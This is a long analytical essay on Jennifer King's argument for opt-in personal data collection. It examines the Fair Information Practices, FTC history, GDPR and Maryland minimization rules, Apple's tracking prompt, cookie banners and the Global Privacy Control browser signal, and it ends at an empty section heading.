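# Jennifer King's case for opt-in data collection in the age of AI

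## What King proposes and why

Jennifer King is an information scientist and the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). She studies what people understand about online privacy and how the design of websites and apps steers their choices. King and Caroline Meinhardt, HAI's policy research manager, argue in the white paper *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) that existing privacy law will be inadequate given AI developers' demand for data, and that companies should stop collecting personal data by default. HAI published the paper on February 22, 2024, and on March 18 it published an interview, *Privacy in an AI Era* (2024), in which King made the case more personally.

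King's argument depends on four terms, which a grocery-delivery app can illustrate. Suppose the app can record a customer's location all day. Under an opt-out rule, it starts recording when she installs it and continues until she finds the setting that stops it. Under an opt-in rule, it records nothing until she says yes to a clear question about location. Data minimization means that an organization may collect only the personal data its stated purpose needs, so the app may collect her address and her order but not the contact list on her phone. Purpose limitation restricts how the organization later uses the data it has collected. A company that took her address to deliver groceries may not use it for an incompatible purpose, such as selling it to an insurer.

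King wants data collection to be opt-in rather than opt-out, which changes who has to act. She also wants data minimization and purpose limitation rules, which bind the company whatever the customer does. Many laws already contain these rules, and much of her argument concerns why they have not been enough.

### Principles for record-keepers

Most privacy laws are based on the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), which a US federal advisory committee set out in 1973 for organizations that keep computerized records on people. King and Meinhardt list the five original practices. No record system may be secret. People must be able to find out what information an organization holds about them and how it is used, correct it, and prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. The organization must keep the data reliable and guard against misuse.

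None of the five principles lets a person refuse to hand over data. King and Meinhardt attribute this to the committee's starting assumption that governments have legitimate reasons to keep records. A tax office, for example, cannot wait for taxpayers to opt in. The committee gave little thought to private companies, because in the early 1970s nobody expected one to gather as much data as a government. When lawmakers later applied the same principles to commerce, they kept the assumption that collection is normal and that it is up to individuals to object afterwards.

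The 1973 text only partly supports King's reading. The committee meant its safeguards to apply to companies too. In the chapter *Recommended Safeguards for Administrative Personal Data Systems*, it called for a law covering all automated personal data systems and urged private organizations to adopt the safeguards without waiting for one. King's reading is better supported on collection itself. The committee drew up questions for anyone planning a data system, including how to achieve the same purpose without collecting the data, but it left organizations to ask themselves those questions. It had no mandate to say when a system should exist, and it doubted that workable criteria were possible.

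Later versions went somewhat further. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, included a principle of limited collection in its 1980 guidelines. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Fred Cate (2006), a law professor at Indiana University, describes the early principles as a broad mixture of substantive limits and procedural rights, which national laws of the 1990s and 2000s reduced to notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. On this account, the lawmakers who narrowed the principles are more to blame than the committee that wrote them. This doesn't undermine King's argument, which requires only that the principles, as laws now apply them, leave collection mostly unrestricted.

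### What the Federal Trade Commission accepted

The American version is especially weak. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, endorsed notice and consent, which King and Meinhardt call a watered-down form of the FIPs. A company posts a privacy policy and treats use of the service as agreement to it, so the customer in the example agrees to all-day tracking by ordering milk. The policy only has to state what the company will do with the data, which may include selling it to anyone.

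King told Stanford HAI that opt-out remained the default because industry had convinced the FTC about 20 years earlier that switching to opt-in would mean no commercial internet. She argues that the internet has long since proved its usefulness, so companies no longer need that excuse.

The Commission's record from the period supports some of this. *Privacy Online* (2000), FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky's testimony to a Senate committee, covers three years of reports. The 1998 survey found that 92% of commercial websites collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The Commission asked Congress for a law on children's data and put off any recommendation about adults. In 1999 a majority of commissioners voted to give self-regulation more time, although a Georgetown University survey had found that only 10% of sites posted disclosures that touched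 on all four principles of notice, choice, access and security. In 2000 the majority asked Congress to legislate for everyone, after a random sample showed that 97% of sites collected identifying information and only a fifth of those followed all four principles even in part.

Industry did win time from the FTC, but the agency did not conclude that privacy rules would kill online business. Pitofsky argued that electronic commerce would fall short of its potential without them. The FTC had strongly supported opt-in for health providers that wanted to reuse patients' information, while its rule on financial data, issued the same month as the testimony, had customers opt out. The law it proposed for websites would have required them to offer a choice about secondary uses, but Pitofsky's outline did not specify whether that choice should be opt-in or opt-out.

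King cites no source in the interview for the argument she attributes to industry. Her version summarizes what companies wanted better than what the Commission believed, and it places too little blame on Congress, which still has not passed a general federal privacy law more than a quarter of a century later. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) say current efforts to reach a bipartisan one are at an impasse.

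### Too many companies to manage

Under the opt-out default, each person must manage her own privacy, a task the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls "privacy self-management" and one that nobody can do. A customer must learn that her grocery app tracks her, work out why she might mind, find the setting, and then do the same for every other service she uses. King and Meinhardt put the number of such relationships in the hundreds or even thousands. Many are with firms that collect data about her without dealing with her directly, such as advertising networks and data brokers, and she cannot opt out because she doesn't know these firms exist.

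Leaving a company is often no solution either. The FIPs treat the individual and the record-keeper as though they had comparable power, but a customer who dislikes one company's terms may find that its few competitors offer the same ones, or that switching costs too much. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to tell companies not to sell their data, but King told Stanford HAI that most Californians don't know their rights, let alone have time to exercise them company by company.

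This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, and it does not depend on any particular reading of history. It is also an argument against careless versions of opt-in, because answering hundreds of requests for permission is a lot of work too. King and Meinhardt treat Europe's cookie banners as the cautionary example.

### What AI changes

Companies collected data by default long before chatbots. King claims that AI makes the practice worse, because developers want more data than advertisers did, and for purposes that people did not have in mind when they shared it. Someone posts a résumé to find work, or a photograph for friends to see, and a developer uses it to train a model. King and Meinhardt predict that competition for training data will push companies to breach data minimization and purpose limitation.

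The harms also extend beyond the person who supplied the data. In the interview, King cites a hiring tool that Amazon built and then found to be biased against women, and false arrests of Black men whom facial recognition software had misidentified. A model can make inferences about people who never used the system and whose data its developers never had, because those people resemble others whose data the developers did have.

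This point is in some tension with the remedy. If one customer refuses tracking but a thousand people like her accept it, the company can still guess a good deal about her from their data. Opt-in helps by shrinking the pool of data, but it does not protect her from those guesses. Asking job applicants for permission would not have made Amazon's tool fair. It might even have made bias harder to detect, since auditors need some demographic data to test for it. King and Meinhardt accept that need and think companies can meet it within purpose limitation rules. They also say that individual rights cannot address harms to groups. Opt-in is therefore one part of their program, and the case for it rests mainly on what it does for individuals.

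### How much data is too much

One alternative is to keep the current default and properly enforce data minimization and purpose limitation. King considers both rules necessary but has doubts about how a regulator applies them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits personal data to what is necessary "in relation to the purposes for which they are processed". The company chooses those purposes. A regulator can see that a firm that only delivers groceries does not need to know where its customers spend their evenings, but a firm that also runs a map service, an advertising business and a voice assistant has a plausible use for almost any personal data. King gave Amazon and Google as examples of such firms when she spoke to Stanford HAI, and called the problem real but not insurmountable.

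Purpose limitation is easier to enforce, because a regulator can compare what a company said with what it did. The FTC has made companies delete both data and the models they trained on it after they misled customers about its use. Excessive collection is harder to prove, and King and Meinhardt expect regulators to catch only the egregious cases unless there is some agreement on what counts as too much.

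King takes a harder line in her more recent work with Saade. They hold that current methods of building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, are incompatible with both principles. The GDPR has contained both since it took effect in 2018, yet they find that no legislation in Europe or the United States has significantly changed what AI developers collect. The rules may be too vague, or regulators may not have enforced them strongly enough. European regulators have also accepted "legitimate interest" as a possible basis for training models. This GDPR provision lets an organization process data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its need. Some of the developers' leeway therefore comes from this provision, and a sharper definition of "necessary" would not remove it.

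Maryland has enacted a stricter test in its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on October 1, 2025, and covers data processing from April 1, 2026. The Act limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer has requested. Companies may collect sensitive data, such as health information, only when it is strictly necessary, and they may not sell it.

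Under the GDPR, a regulator compares the data a company collects with the company's purposes, while in Maryland she compares it with what the customer ordered. A company in Maryland therefore cannot use its map service or advertising business to justify collecting more data from someone who asked for groceries. Maryland's limit on collection also applies even if the customer consents to more, which makes it stricter than opt-in on this point.

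Maryland's tighter wording meets much of King's objection, but not all of it. Companies still design and describe their own products. If a grocery firm advertises "personalized shopping", years of purchase history can seem necessary to provide what the customer requested, and someone has to decide whether they are. The Act also lets companies sell ordinary personal data and use it for targeted advertising unless people opt out. The consumer protection division of the state attorney general's office enforces the Act, and until April 2027 it may give a company at least 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Eight months of coverage is too short to show whether the tighter wording leads to cases that looser wording would not. I think King is right about minimization as most laws now phrase it, but Maryland's Act gives some reason to think the problem is partly in the drafting.

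### Protective settings from the start

King told Stanford HAI that companies should collect nothing about her while she browses until she makes an affirmative choice, such as creating an account. Under notice and consent, a user who creates an account agrees to everything in the privacy policy. King and Meinhardt instead propose privacy by default, in which every account starts on the most protective setting and the user decides whether to loosen it. The grocery customer who signs up would share her address and her order, but location history would stay off unless she turned it on.

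They take the idea from children's privacy rules and would extend it to adults. In *A Bill Designed to Protect Kids Could Change the Internet*, King (2022) had already defended a California bill that required online services likely to attract children to give them the highest privacy settings by default. A service could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the same protection, so the bill could protect adults too. King noted that a similar British code had been in force for a year without age checks proliferating, and that Google had switched off location history for users under 18.

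The British experience shows that large companies can change their defaults when a regulator insists. It is much weaker evidence that they could do the same for adults, whose data brings in far more advertising money. The California model became law, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in September 2023, five months before the white paper appeared.

Defaults achieve little if companies can nag people out of them, so King and Meinhardt want limits on what companies may ask. Regulators would give guidance on which uses of data a company may ask its customers to accept, or the law would set limits through a duty of loyalty, which would oblige the company to act in its customers' interest. Rules would also have to settle how specific a request must be. A company that wants to train AI on customer data might have to ask about one named product, or it might be allowed to ask about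 training in general. The white paper leaves that choice to regulators. The choice matters because a single yes to "any training purpose" would look much like the present system.

When consumers opt out of the sale of their data, the CCPA bans dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into a choice. King and Meinhardt want equally strict oversight of opt-in requests. Oversight is probably more important for those requests, because under opt-in a company earns nothing from a person's data until that person agrees.

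King and Meinhardt's example of needless collection is the mobile phone number. Americans can keep their number when they change carriers, so it can identify them for years, much as a Social Security number does. Many online services now require one at sign-up even when they could provide the service without it. They call this a clear overreach. Companies can reply that a phone number helps secure an account, which is sometimes true. The example best shows why opt-in needs to be paired with data minimization, because a customer who cannot open an account without giving her number will give it, and her agreement then means very little.

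Opt-in data collection doesn't require constant permission requests. King and Meinhardt accept that digital services need some data and that many requests for it are reasonable. They prefer a few well-timed questions, like Apple's tracking prompt, and software that passes on a person's standing preferences.

To the objection that all this would stall AI, King and Meinhardt answer that it would not cripple data-intensive industries, and that slowing some progress may be "a feature, not a bug". They point to research in which carefully chosen data replaced much larger collections, including TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories used to train small language models to write coherent English. Small models are weak evidence about the largest ones, and King and Meinhardt grant that ChatGPT seems to have gained from its massive dataset. Their willingness to accept slower progress is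 the stronger part of their answer.

Account settings do not cover material that developers have already scraped from the public web. King and Meinhardt also suggest rules for the AI data supply chain that would make developers document where training data came from and whether people consented to its use. In addition, they suggest data intermediaries that would manage and negotiate permissions on people's behalf.

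## Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

Europeans have answered cookie banners on websites for well over a decade, and iPhone users have answered Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompts in apps since 2021. King and Meinhardt call the cookie banner a prime example of how not to end data collection by default, but they count ATT among the best evidence so far that people choose privacy when asked clearly. Both systems request permission before tracking begins, but they differ in who writes the request, how often it appears, and what happens when someone refuses.

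### Why the banners failed

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that it can recognize the browser later. An online shop uses one to remember what is in a shopper's basket. An advertising network whose code runs on thousands of sites can also place a cookie and read it on each of them. This lets the network follow one person from a newspaper to a pharmacy to a job board and build a profile of her.

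The European Union's main law on cookies is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. It originally required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them opt out. A 2009 amendment required sites to get consent first, except for cookies strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. Because each site had to ask separately, sites added cookie banners.

King and Meinhardt argue that this approach does not scale. Someone who visits ten new sites a day sees more than 3,600 banners a year, which take about five hours at five seconds each. A harmless cookie and an invasive one get the same kind of notice, and many people still don't understand what cookies do. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) also blame legal jargon and deceptive design. They call the result consent fatigue, where people see so many complicated requests that they stop paying attention.

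The company that writes a cookie banner usually benefits when users consent, and small design choices can greatly affect how many do. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) summarizes two experiments on this. In one, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed eight banner designs to 40 Americans. Participants consented 55% of the time overall, but 77% when the banner had no button for refusing immediately. The effect is large, though it comes from a small sample.

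Utz and colleagues (2019) ran three field experiments on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors, varying the banner's position, wording and choices. Between 67% and 83% of the visitors who responded to the banner agreed, but only 4% to 42% responded, depending on the design. Even at the top of both ranges, about 35% of all visitors consented. The default determines whether the other 65% are counted as consenting, and under opt-in they are not.

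The GDPR has since improved the banners, and many now have a "reject all" button. King and Meinhardt acknowledge this but still find the banners a source of friction and annoyance.

### How Apple's prompt works

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code that lets companies recognize the same device in different apps. Under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), before an app can access this code, it must show a standard screen asking the user for permission to track her activity across other companies' apps and websites. The developer adds a sentence or two explaining why. In most of the world, the two buttons are labeled "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track".

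King and Meinhardt write that users see the tracking prompt when they first open an app. Developers can also show it later; a game can wait until the player reaches a new level, as Kraft and colleagues point out. Developers normally get only one try, because iOS stores the answer, and they may not ask minors at all. Users can refuse every app at once with a switch in the phone's settings.

If a user refuses, iOS gives the app a string of zeros instead of the identifier. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026), a guide for marketers, describes Apple's other rules for developers. Without permission, an app may not link its data with other companies' data to target ads or measure whether they worked, or pass data to brokers. Matching people by scrambled email addresses also counts as tracking. Apps may not reward users who agree or withhold features from those who refuse.

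iOS itself replaces the identifier with zeros when a user refuses tracking, but the other rules depend on developers obeying them and on Apple checking. Kollnig and colleagues (2022) examined 1,759 apps from the British App Store and found that the share that could read the identifier fell from 51% to 25% under ATT. Many apps could still collect technical details about the phone, which can be enough to recognize it without the identifier.

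Since 2012, Apple had let people refuse ad tracking through a setting called Limit Ad Tracking, but apps could track them until they found the setting and turned it on. Apple reversed this default in iOS 14.5, released on April 26, 2021. Apps now had to ask permission through an on-screen prompt, and they couldn't read the device's advertising identifier until the user agreed.

ATT still requires a separate choice for each service, as cookie banners do. It is less tiring because people install far fewer apps than they visit websites, the prompt looks the same each time, and one tap completes the choice. The company that wants the data also has little control over the prompt's wording.

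### How many people refuse

King and Meinhardt cite an industry-wide average of 70% of users opting out, with higher rates in the United States and Europe. A month later, King told Stanford HAI that the marketing industry estimates that 80% to 90% of people who see Apple's prompt say no. Early reports gave similar figures. Rijo writes that 11% to 15% of users agreed to tracking soon after the launch.

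According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the measurement firm Adjust found that an average of 38% of people agreed to tracking when shown Apple's prompt in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier. The remaining 62% is a clear majority but well below King's range for refusals.

The figures also differ because reports measure different things. The refusal rate covers only users who saw the prompt, while advertisers often care about the share of all users they can track. Suppose an app has one million iPhone users, of whom 100,000 are minors, 180,000 have switched off all tracking requests, and 180,000 have not yet been asked. The app asks the remaining 540,000, and 38% agree. Its refusal rate is 62%, but it can track only about 205,000 people, which leaves nearly 80% of its users untracked.

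Kraft and colleagues used data on billions of ad displays in 19 countries to measure the share of advertising traffic that companies could track. After ATT changed the default, that share fell from 73% to 18% in the United States.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized experiment. But Apple made the change worldwide at once, with nearly the same screen in every app, and Americans' feelings about tracking are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Most of the drop must come from the new default and the prompt, which supports King's view that defaults decide the outcome for most people. The drop is weaker evidence that most people object to tracking, because most of the 73% who "accepted" it under the old rule had done nothing, and some of the users outside the 18% who accepted it under the new rule were never asked.

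### What a refusal leaves alone

ATT applies to tracking across companies, not to the data an app collects for its own use. If a customer refuses tracking in her grocery app, the app may still record everything she buys and use it to choose the ads it shows her. It may also record her location if she has allowed that separately. Apple also provides a second identifier that lets a developer follow a device across all of the developer's apps. A company with thirty popular apps can therefore learn much more about someone who refuses tracking than a company with one app can.

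King's proposal goes much further than ATT because it would also cover the data an app collects for itself. ATT shows that a large technology company can apply an opt-in rule to hundreds of millions of people, but not how people would answer if an app asked to keep their purchase history, or whether they would tolerate a separate question for each kind of data.

### What opt-in costs

The most common objection to opt-in is that advertising pays for free services, and advertisers pay more when they can track people. Kraft and colleagues found that ads shown to trackable users sold for 51% more. They calculate that Apple's tracking prompt cut American publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users by 21%.

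An example shows where this number comes from. Suppose an app shows one million ads, and each thousand ads earn $1.00 when the users are untrackable and $1.51 when they are trackable. If 73% of the ads go to trackable users, the app earns about $1,372. If only 18% do, it earns about $1,092, roughly a fifth less.

This calculation may overstate the loss. Advertisers may bid more for users who can't be tracked once trackable users become scarce, which would shrink the price gap. Koschella also runs an advertising technology company, so he has a stake in the question. Kraft and colleagues list studies of web cookies in which estimates of tracking's value vary widely. Revenue without tracking was 52% lower in one study, 20% to 30% lower in another, and only 4% lower in a third.

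If the losses were ruinous, many free apps should have started charging. The economist Reinhold Kesler studied four years of data, using apps in Google's store as a comparison, and found that ATT raised the likelihood of an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000, according to PPC Land. Free apps clearly survived, but this does not prove that users lost nothing. Developers may have made up the money in other ways, such as subscriptions or more ads, and some may have closed.

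King and Meinhardt reply that limits on collection would not cripple data-intensive industries. This fits the evidence reasonably well, but it is less convincing for small publishers. Losing a fifth of its revenue can wipe out a small ad-funded app's profit, and such an app has no large store of its own data to use instead. It can still sell ads that match its content, such as an ad for running shoes in a running app, but these usually earn less. Data minimization might narrow the gap between large and small firms, because it would also restrict what large firms collect in their own apps. King and Meinhardt don't discuss this effect, and it would not restore the small publisher's lost income.

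### Does Apple's prompt favor Apple?

Apple designs the ATT prompt for other companies' advertising and also runs its own advertising business. It shows personalized ads in its App Store and its News and Stocks apps without using the ATT prompt, arguing that it doesn't combine its data with other companies' data. Rijo notes that Apple didn't ask permission for these ads until iOS 15 in September 2021. It now uses a separate prompt.

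The two prompts pushed users in opposite directions, according to the preliminary assessment of the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. The ATT prompt had a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", while Apple's own prompt spoke of "personalised advertising". Nick Heer, a writer quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), noticed that the button for refusing was at the top of the ATT prompt but at the bottom of Apple's. Apple also has a financial reason to prefer apps that charge, because it often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue.

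European regulators have acted on these complaints in different ways, which PPC Land sets out:

- France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. Its competition authority found that the way Apple had implemented ATT between April 2021 and July 2023 was needlessly complex and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage.
- Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, because developers had to ask for consent twice, once under privacy law and once under Apple's rules.
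- Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine. Apple made binding commitments, which last seven years under an independent monitor.

The German case over ATT ended without a finding of infringement, and Apple rejected the authority's preliminary assessment. The German advertising federation ZAW (2026), one of the complainants, is therefore not quite right to say the authority found that ATT broke competition law. In October 2025, Apple warned that it might have to withdraw ATT in Europe (MacRumors, *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe*, 2025). In August 2026, it told Reuters that the commitments allow it to keep the feature (*Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*).

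Apple released a new European prompt with iOS 27.2 in late October 2026. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania must use it, while developers elsewhere in the EU may choose whether to. Apple's sample screen asks for permission to "link" a user's activity with other companies' data and does not mention tracking. The button for refusing now says "Reject". Under the German commitments, developers can write up to 4,000 characters about why they want the data.

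Developers across the EU may also ask again a year after each answer. In Germany they may ask one extra time straight away, including people who turned down the old prompt (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*). Anyone who has switched off all requests is exempt.

None of this is an argument against opt-in itself. Andreas Mundt, head of the German authority, said that Apple may protect its users better than the law requires, as long as it doesn't favor its own services. He also said that raising consent rates was not the aim. King and Meinhardt offer a partial answer, which is to let people pass their preferences to software that works across operating systems. A company that sells advertising would then have less control over the consent question.

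The objection weakens ATT as evidence of what people want. If the old prompt steered users towards refusing, some of the 62% or 80% who refused were responding to the design. Refusals under the more neutral prompt should be better evidence, but that prompt has been in use for only about six weeks. The remedy also involves long explanations, extra pages and yearly requests, which are much of what made the cookie banners King criticizes tiring. Developers in Germany can now combine Apple's request with the one that privacy law requires, so some users will at least see one screen instead of two.

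### Can people judge what they agree to?

A deeper objection is that no prompt, however well designed, can make consent mean much. The GDPR requires consent to be informed, but a person who lets a game track her cannot know which brokers will hold the data in five years, or what they could infer by combining it with other records. Each disclosure looks harmless at the time. Opt-in does not solve Solove's problem of privacy self-management, because she still has to judge each request.

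Kyi and colleagues add that children and people who can't read the language of a notice may be unable to give informed consent. They also note that messages and photographs reveal things about people who were never asked for consent, and that companies find new uses for data years after collecting it, when going back to everyone for permission may be impractical.

They propose "consent assemblies" instead. A randomly chosen group, representative of the people affected, would hear from companies and other interested parties, discuss a proposed use of data, and decide whether to allow it and on what conditions. Its members would have time to understand a question that millions of people now answer in a second. The idea is still a thought experiment, and one difficulty is that an assembly's approval could bind someone who would have refused.

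King already accepts much of this critique. She wrote a World Economic Forum article titled *Online privacy notices don't work. Here are 9 alternatives*, and she told Stanford HAI that "doubling down on individual rights isn't sufficient". The data intermediaries she favors would also have a group negotiate for its members.

Unlike the strongest critics, she would keep the individual's right to refuse. The best defense of that position is that opt-in relies less on people's judgment than opt-out does, because it protects someone who doesn't understand the risks and does nothing. The protection is weaker once a request is on the screen, since most of the German shoppers who responded to a banner agreed to it. A tap on "Allow" is weak evidence that the person understood the risk, so much of the protection has to come from the limits that King and Meinhardt would place on what companies may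 ask.

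## Global Privacy Control, a browser signal for refusing data sales

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that sends every website a person visits a signal not to sell or share her data. King and Meinhardt want people to be able to delegate such choices to software that isn't limited to a single company's system, and they offer GPC as an example of the direction to take.

### How the signal works

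A browser loads a web page by sending a request for the page and often dozens more for its images, scripts and ads. Each request carries headers, short lines of text that give the server information such as the user's preferred language. When a user switches GPC on, her browser adds the header "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request. It also sets the property "navigator.globalPrivacyControl" to true, so code on the page can read her choice.

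*Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the signal's technical specification, allows the GPC header only one value, 1. If the setting is off, the browser sends no GPC header. The signal can therefore express refusal but not consent, and it cannot distinguish an advertiser from a medical researcher. The specification doesn't allow extra detail because developers tend to check such headers for an exact match, which any addition would break.

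The signal blocks nothing by itself, so it relies on laws such as the CCPA, which requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share personal data. "Sharing" here means passing data to another company for ads based on people's activity across different sites. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026), a business has at most 15 business days to stop selling and sharing data linked to that browser or device, and it must pass the refusal on to any company that received the data in the meantime. Since January 2026, it must also show visitors whether it has processed their signal.

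If a customer turns on GPC on her laptop and visits her grocer's website without logging in, the grocer must stop selling data linked to the laptop, but it may not know that she also uses its app on her phone. If she logs in, her refusal covers all data linked to her account. The signal overrides any earlier agreement to data sales on that site, although the grocer may point out the conflict and ask her again.

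GPC is not yet an official web standard. The privacy group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets those standards, adopted it as a formal project in November 2024 and published the current Working Draft on June 11, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining GPC*. The W3C's design reviewers, the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), finished examining it in October. W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026) gives their verdict as "satisfied, but with concerns". The reviewers worried that a signal tied to particular American laws, with no way to extend it, might not spread worldwide.

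King and Meinhardt wrote in 2024 that a move to GPC could not happen until the W3C made it a standard and laws enforced it. States have acted without waiting for the W3C, and at least a dozen now require businesses to honor such signals, according to the California agency's count.

### Why Do Not Track failed

The Global Privacy Control header is nearly identical to an earlier one, Do Not Track ("DNT: 1"), which was named after the American registry that lets people refuse telemarketing calls (dxsrc, 2026, *Do Not Track*). Work on Do Not Track began at the W3C in 2009, and every major browser eventually offered it. But no law required websites to obey it, and many ignored it. California required sites only to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal.

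GPC's designers based it on an existing legal right. California passed the CCPA in 2018, a coalition of researchers, browser makers and publishers proposed the signal in 2020, and the state began requiring businesses to honor it in January 2021. GPC is technically similar to the earlier Do Not Track header, but a California business that ignores GPC breaks the law. This supports King's view that software needs regulation behind it.

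### One choice instead of thousands

King values GPC mainly because it removes most of the work of opting out company by company. She told Stanford HAI that Californians who opt out by hand must also repeat the process every two years.

The links for opting out manually are also easy to miss. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, presented his research on the subject at a California Privacy Protection Agency session in August 2026. He and Maggie Van Nortwick found that most of the "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" links required by the CCPA were at the very bottom of the homepage. About 40% had too little contrast with the background to meet basic accessibility guidelines.

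Wilson also described a technical advantage of GPC. Advertising code on a page may load before the software that records a visitor's privacy choices, so it can collect her data and pass it on before the site has checked whether she refused. The browser sends the GPC signal with its first request, so the site can check her choice before it loads anyone else's code.

Amazon received about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of advertising based on activity across sites. The large majority came from visits with GPC already on, according to an Amazon statement quoted in the W3C submission. Customers would be very unlikely to submit that many requests by hand, but the total is not a count of the people who use the signal, because one person can account for many visits.

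### Still an opt-out

King and Meinhardt acknowledge GPC's limits. It covers the sale of data and its use for targeted advertising, but not what a site collects for itself. The law does not require browsers to turn it on by default. It works only in browsers, not in phone apps, and several major browsers lacked it when King and Meinhardt wrote.

GPC is therefore a step toward King's goal, but it is not opt-in. If the grocery customer never opens her browser settings, the grocer may sell her data. Even with GPC on, the grocer may record everything she looks at on its website and use that record to choose its own ads or train an AI model. Under King's proposal, the grocer would need her agreement before collecting this data.

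The specification lets a browser send the signal by default if that matches what its users expect. If every browser did so and every site obeyed, companies would need each person's permission before selling their data, almost as they would under an opt-in rule. But sites could still collect data themselves, which would favor companies that already hold a lot of data about their own users, as Apple's prompt does.

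King sometimes describes GPC imprecisely. She told Stanford HAI that it "prevents" other companies from placing cookies, but it only asks the site to comply. She and Meinhardt also write that the CCPA lets a company decline the signal if it offers other ways to opt out. California's regulations now require businesses to honor the signal, so the law is stronger on this point than they describe.

### California's browser law

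In the same interview, King welcomed a new California bill on opt-out signals in browsers as "exactly what we need". The bill, AB 3048, would have required browsers and phone operating systems to offer such a signal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the mandate on operating systems and argued that developers should address such design questions before regulators did.

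Legislators returned with a narrower bill, AB 566, which applies only to browsers. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* reports that Google organized opposition through a group it funds but did not publicly oppose the bill. The bill still passed the Senate 31 to 7 and the Assembly 57 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566* (2025). Newsom signed it on October 8, 2025.

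From January 1, 2027, California law requires every browser to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) confirms that this applies to browsers on phones as well as computers. Browser makers must explain how the signal works, but they are not liable if a website ignores it. The law also lets the California Privacy Protection Agency write detailed rules. The agency's August 2026 overview mentions the law's requirement for browsers but no additional rules for them.

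As recently as August 2026, Chrome, Safari and Edge all lacked built-in support, though people could install extensions. With less than a month to go before the deadline, all three are moving:

- **Edge:** Microsoft had begun rolling out a built-in setting by late October, as Marteklas (2026), in *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*, reported.
- **Safari:** Apple included GPC in a test version of Safari 27.3. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found that it worked but that users had to turn it on themselves. The checkbox was in the "Advanced" tab, while Apple's own anti-tracking features were in the "Privacy" tab.
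- **Chrome:** Czarnecki (2026), in *Intent to Prototype*, announced work on the feature in January. Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported in August that the setting would probably appear only where the law demands it.

Privacy advocates had told The Markup that browser makers would find it easier to offer the setting to all Americans than to Californians alone. Cubbins's report suggests that Google may instead restrict where it offers the setting, though it could still reach a large part of the country because a dozen states require sites to honor the signal.

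A lawyer quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, feared that browsers might adopt competing signals because AB 566 doesn't name one. So far all three companies have chosen GPC. Another lawyer told IAPP that much would depend on whether browsers turned the signal on by default and how prominently they displayed it. The law doesn't specify either. A checkbox in Safari's "Advanced" tab is far more like Apple's old Limit Ad Tracking setting than the prompt that replaced it. The old setting left most American advertising traffic trackable, so a hidden switch probably won't stop the sale of most people's data.

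### How many sites obey

About 385,000 websites had published a small file declaring support for GPC by August 2026, according to the W3C submission. The file shows that a site's operator knows about the signal, but not that the site complies with it.

In a March 2026 audit, webXray visited 7,634 popular sites from a home internet address in California with GPC switched on, and recorded which ones still set advertising cookies. PPC Land reports that 55% did, or about 4,200 sites. webXray also tested eleven Google-certified consent tools, which websites use to manage visitors' choices, and found that none blocked Google's cookies after an opt-out.

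The audit is good evidence that turning on GPC often fails to stop advertising cookies, but its 55% figure is weaker evidence of how often companies break the law. Some of the sites may fall outside the CCPA, and an advertising cookie doesn't prove that a site sold or shared data. Google says it switches to non-personalized ads when it receives the signal from users in states where GPC applies, so some of those cookies may have accompanied lawful ads. The test could also have missed violations, because a site can send data from its own servers directly to a company such as Meta, and a test that only monitors the browser would not detect that.

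Regulators have found violations. California investigators opted out on the health information site Healthline through its cookie banner, its opt-out link and GPC, but the site still set 118 advertising cookies. Healthline settled for $1.55 million in July 2025. Disney settled for $2.75 million in February 2026 over failures to honor opt-outs. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of companies that appeared to ignore GPC.

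GPC has been enforced far more than Do Not Track was, but enforcement is modest compared with the audit's results. The California agency lists five GPC cases since 2022, totaling just under $8 million. A sum of that size is unlikely to outweigh the value of tracking for a company like Disney, although the legal costs and publicity may matter more than the payment.

### A setback in Europe

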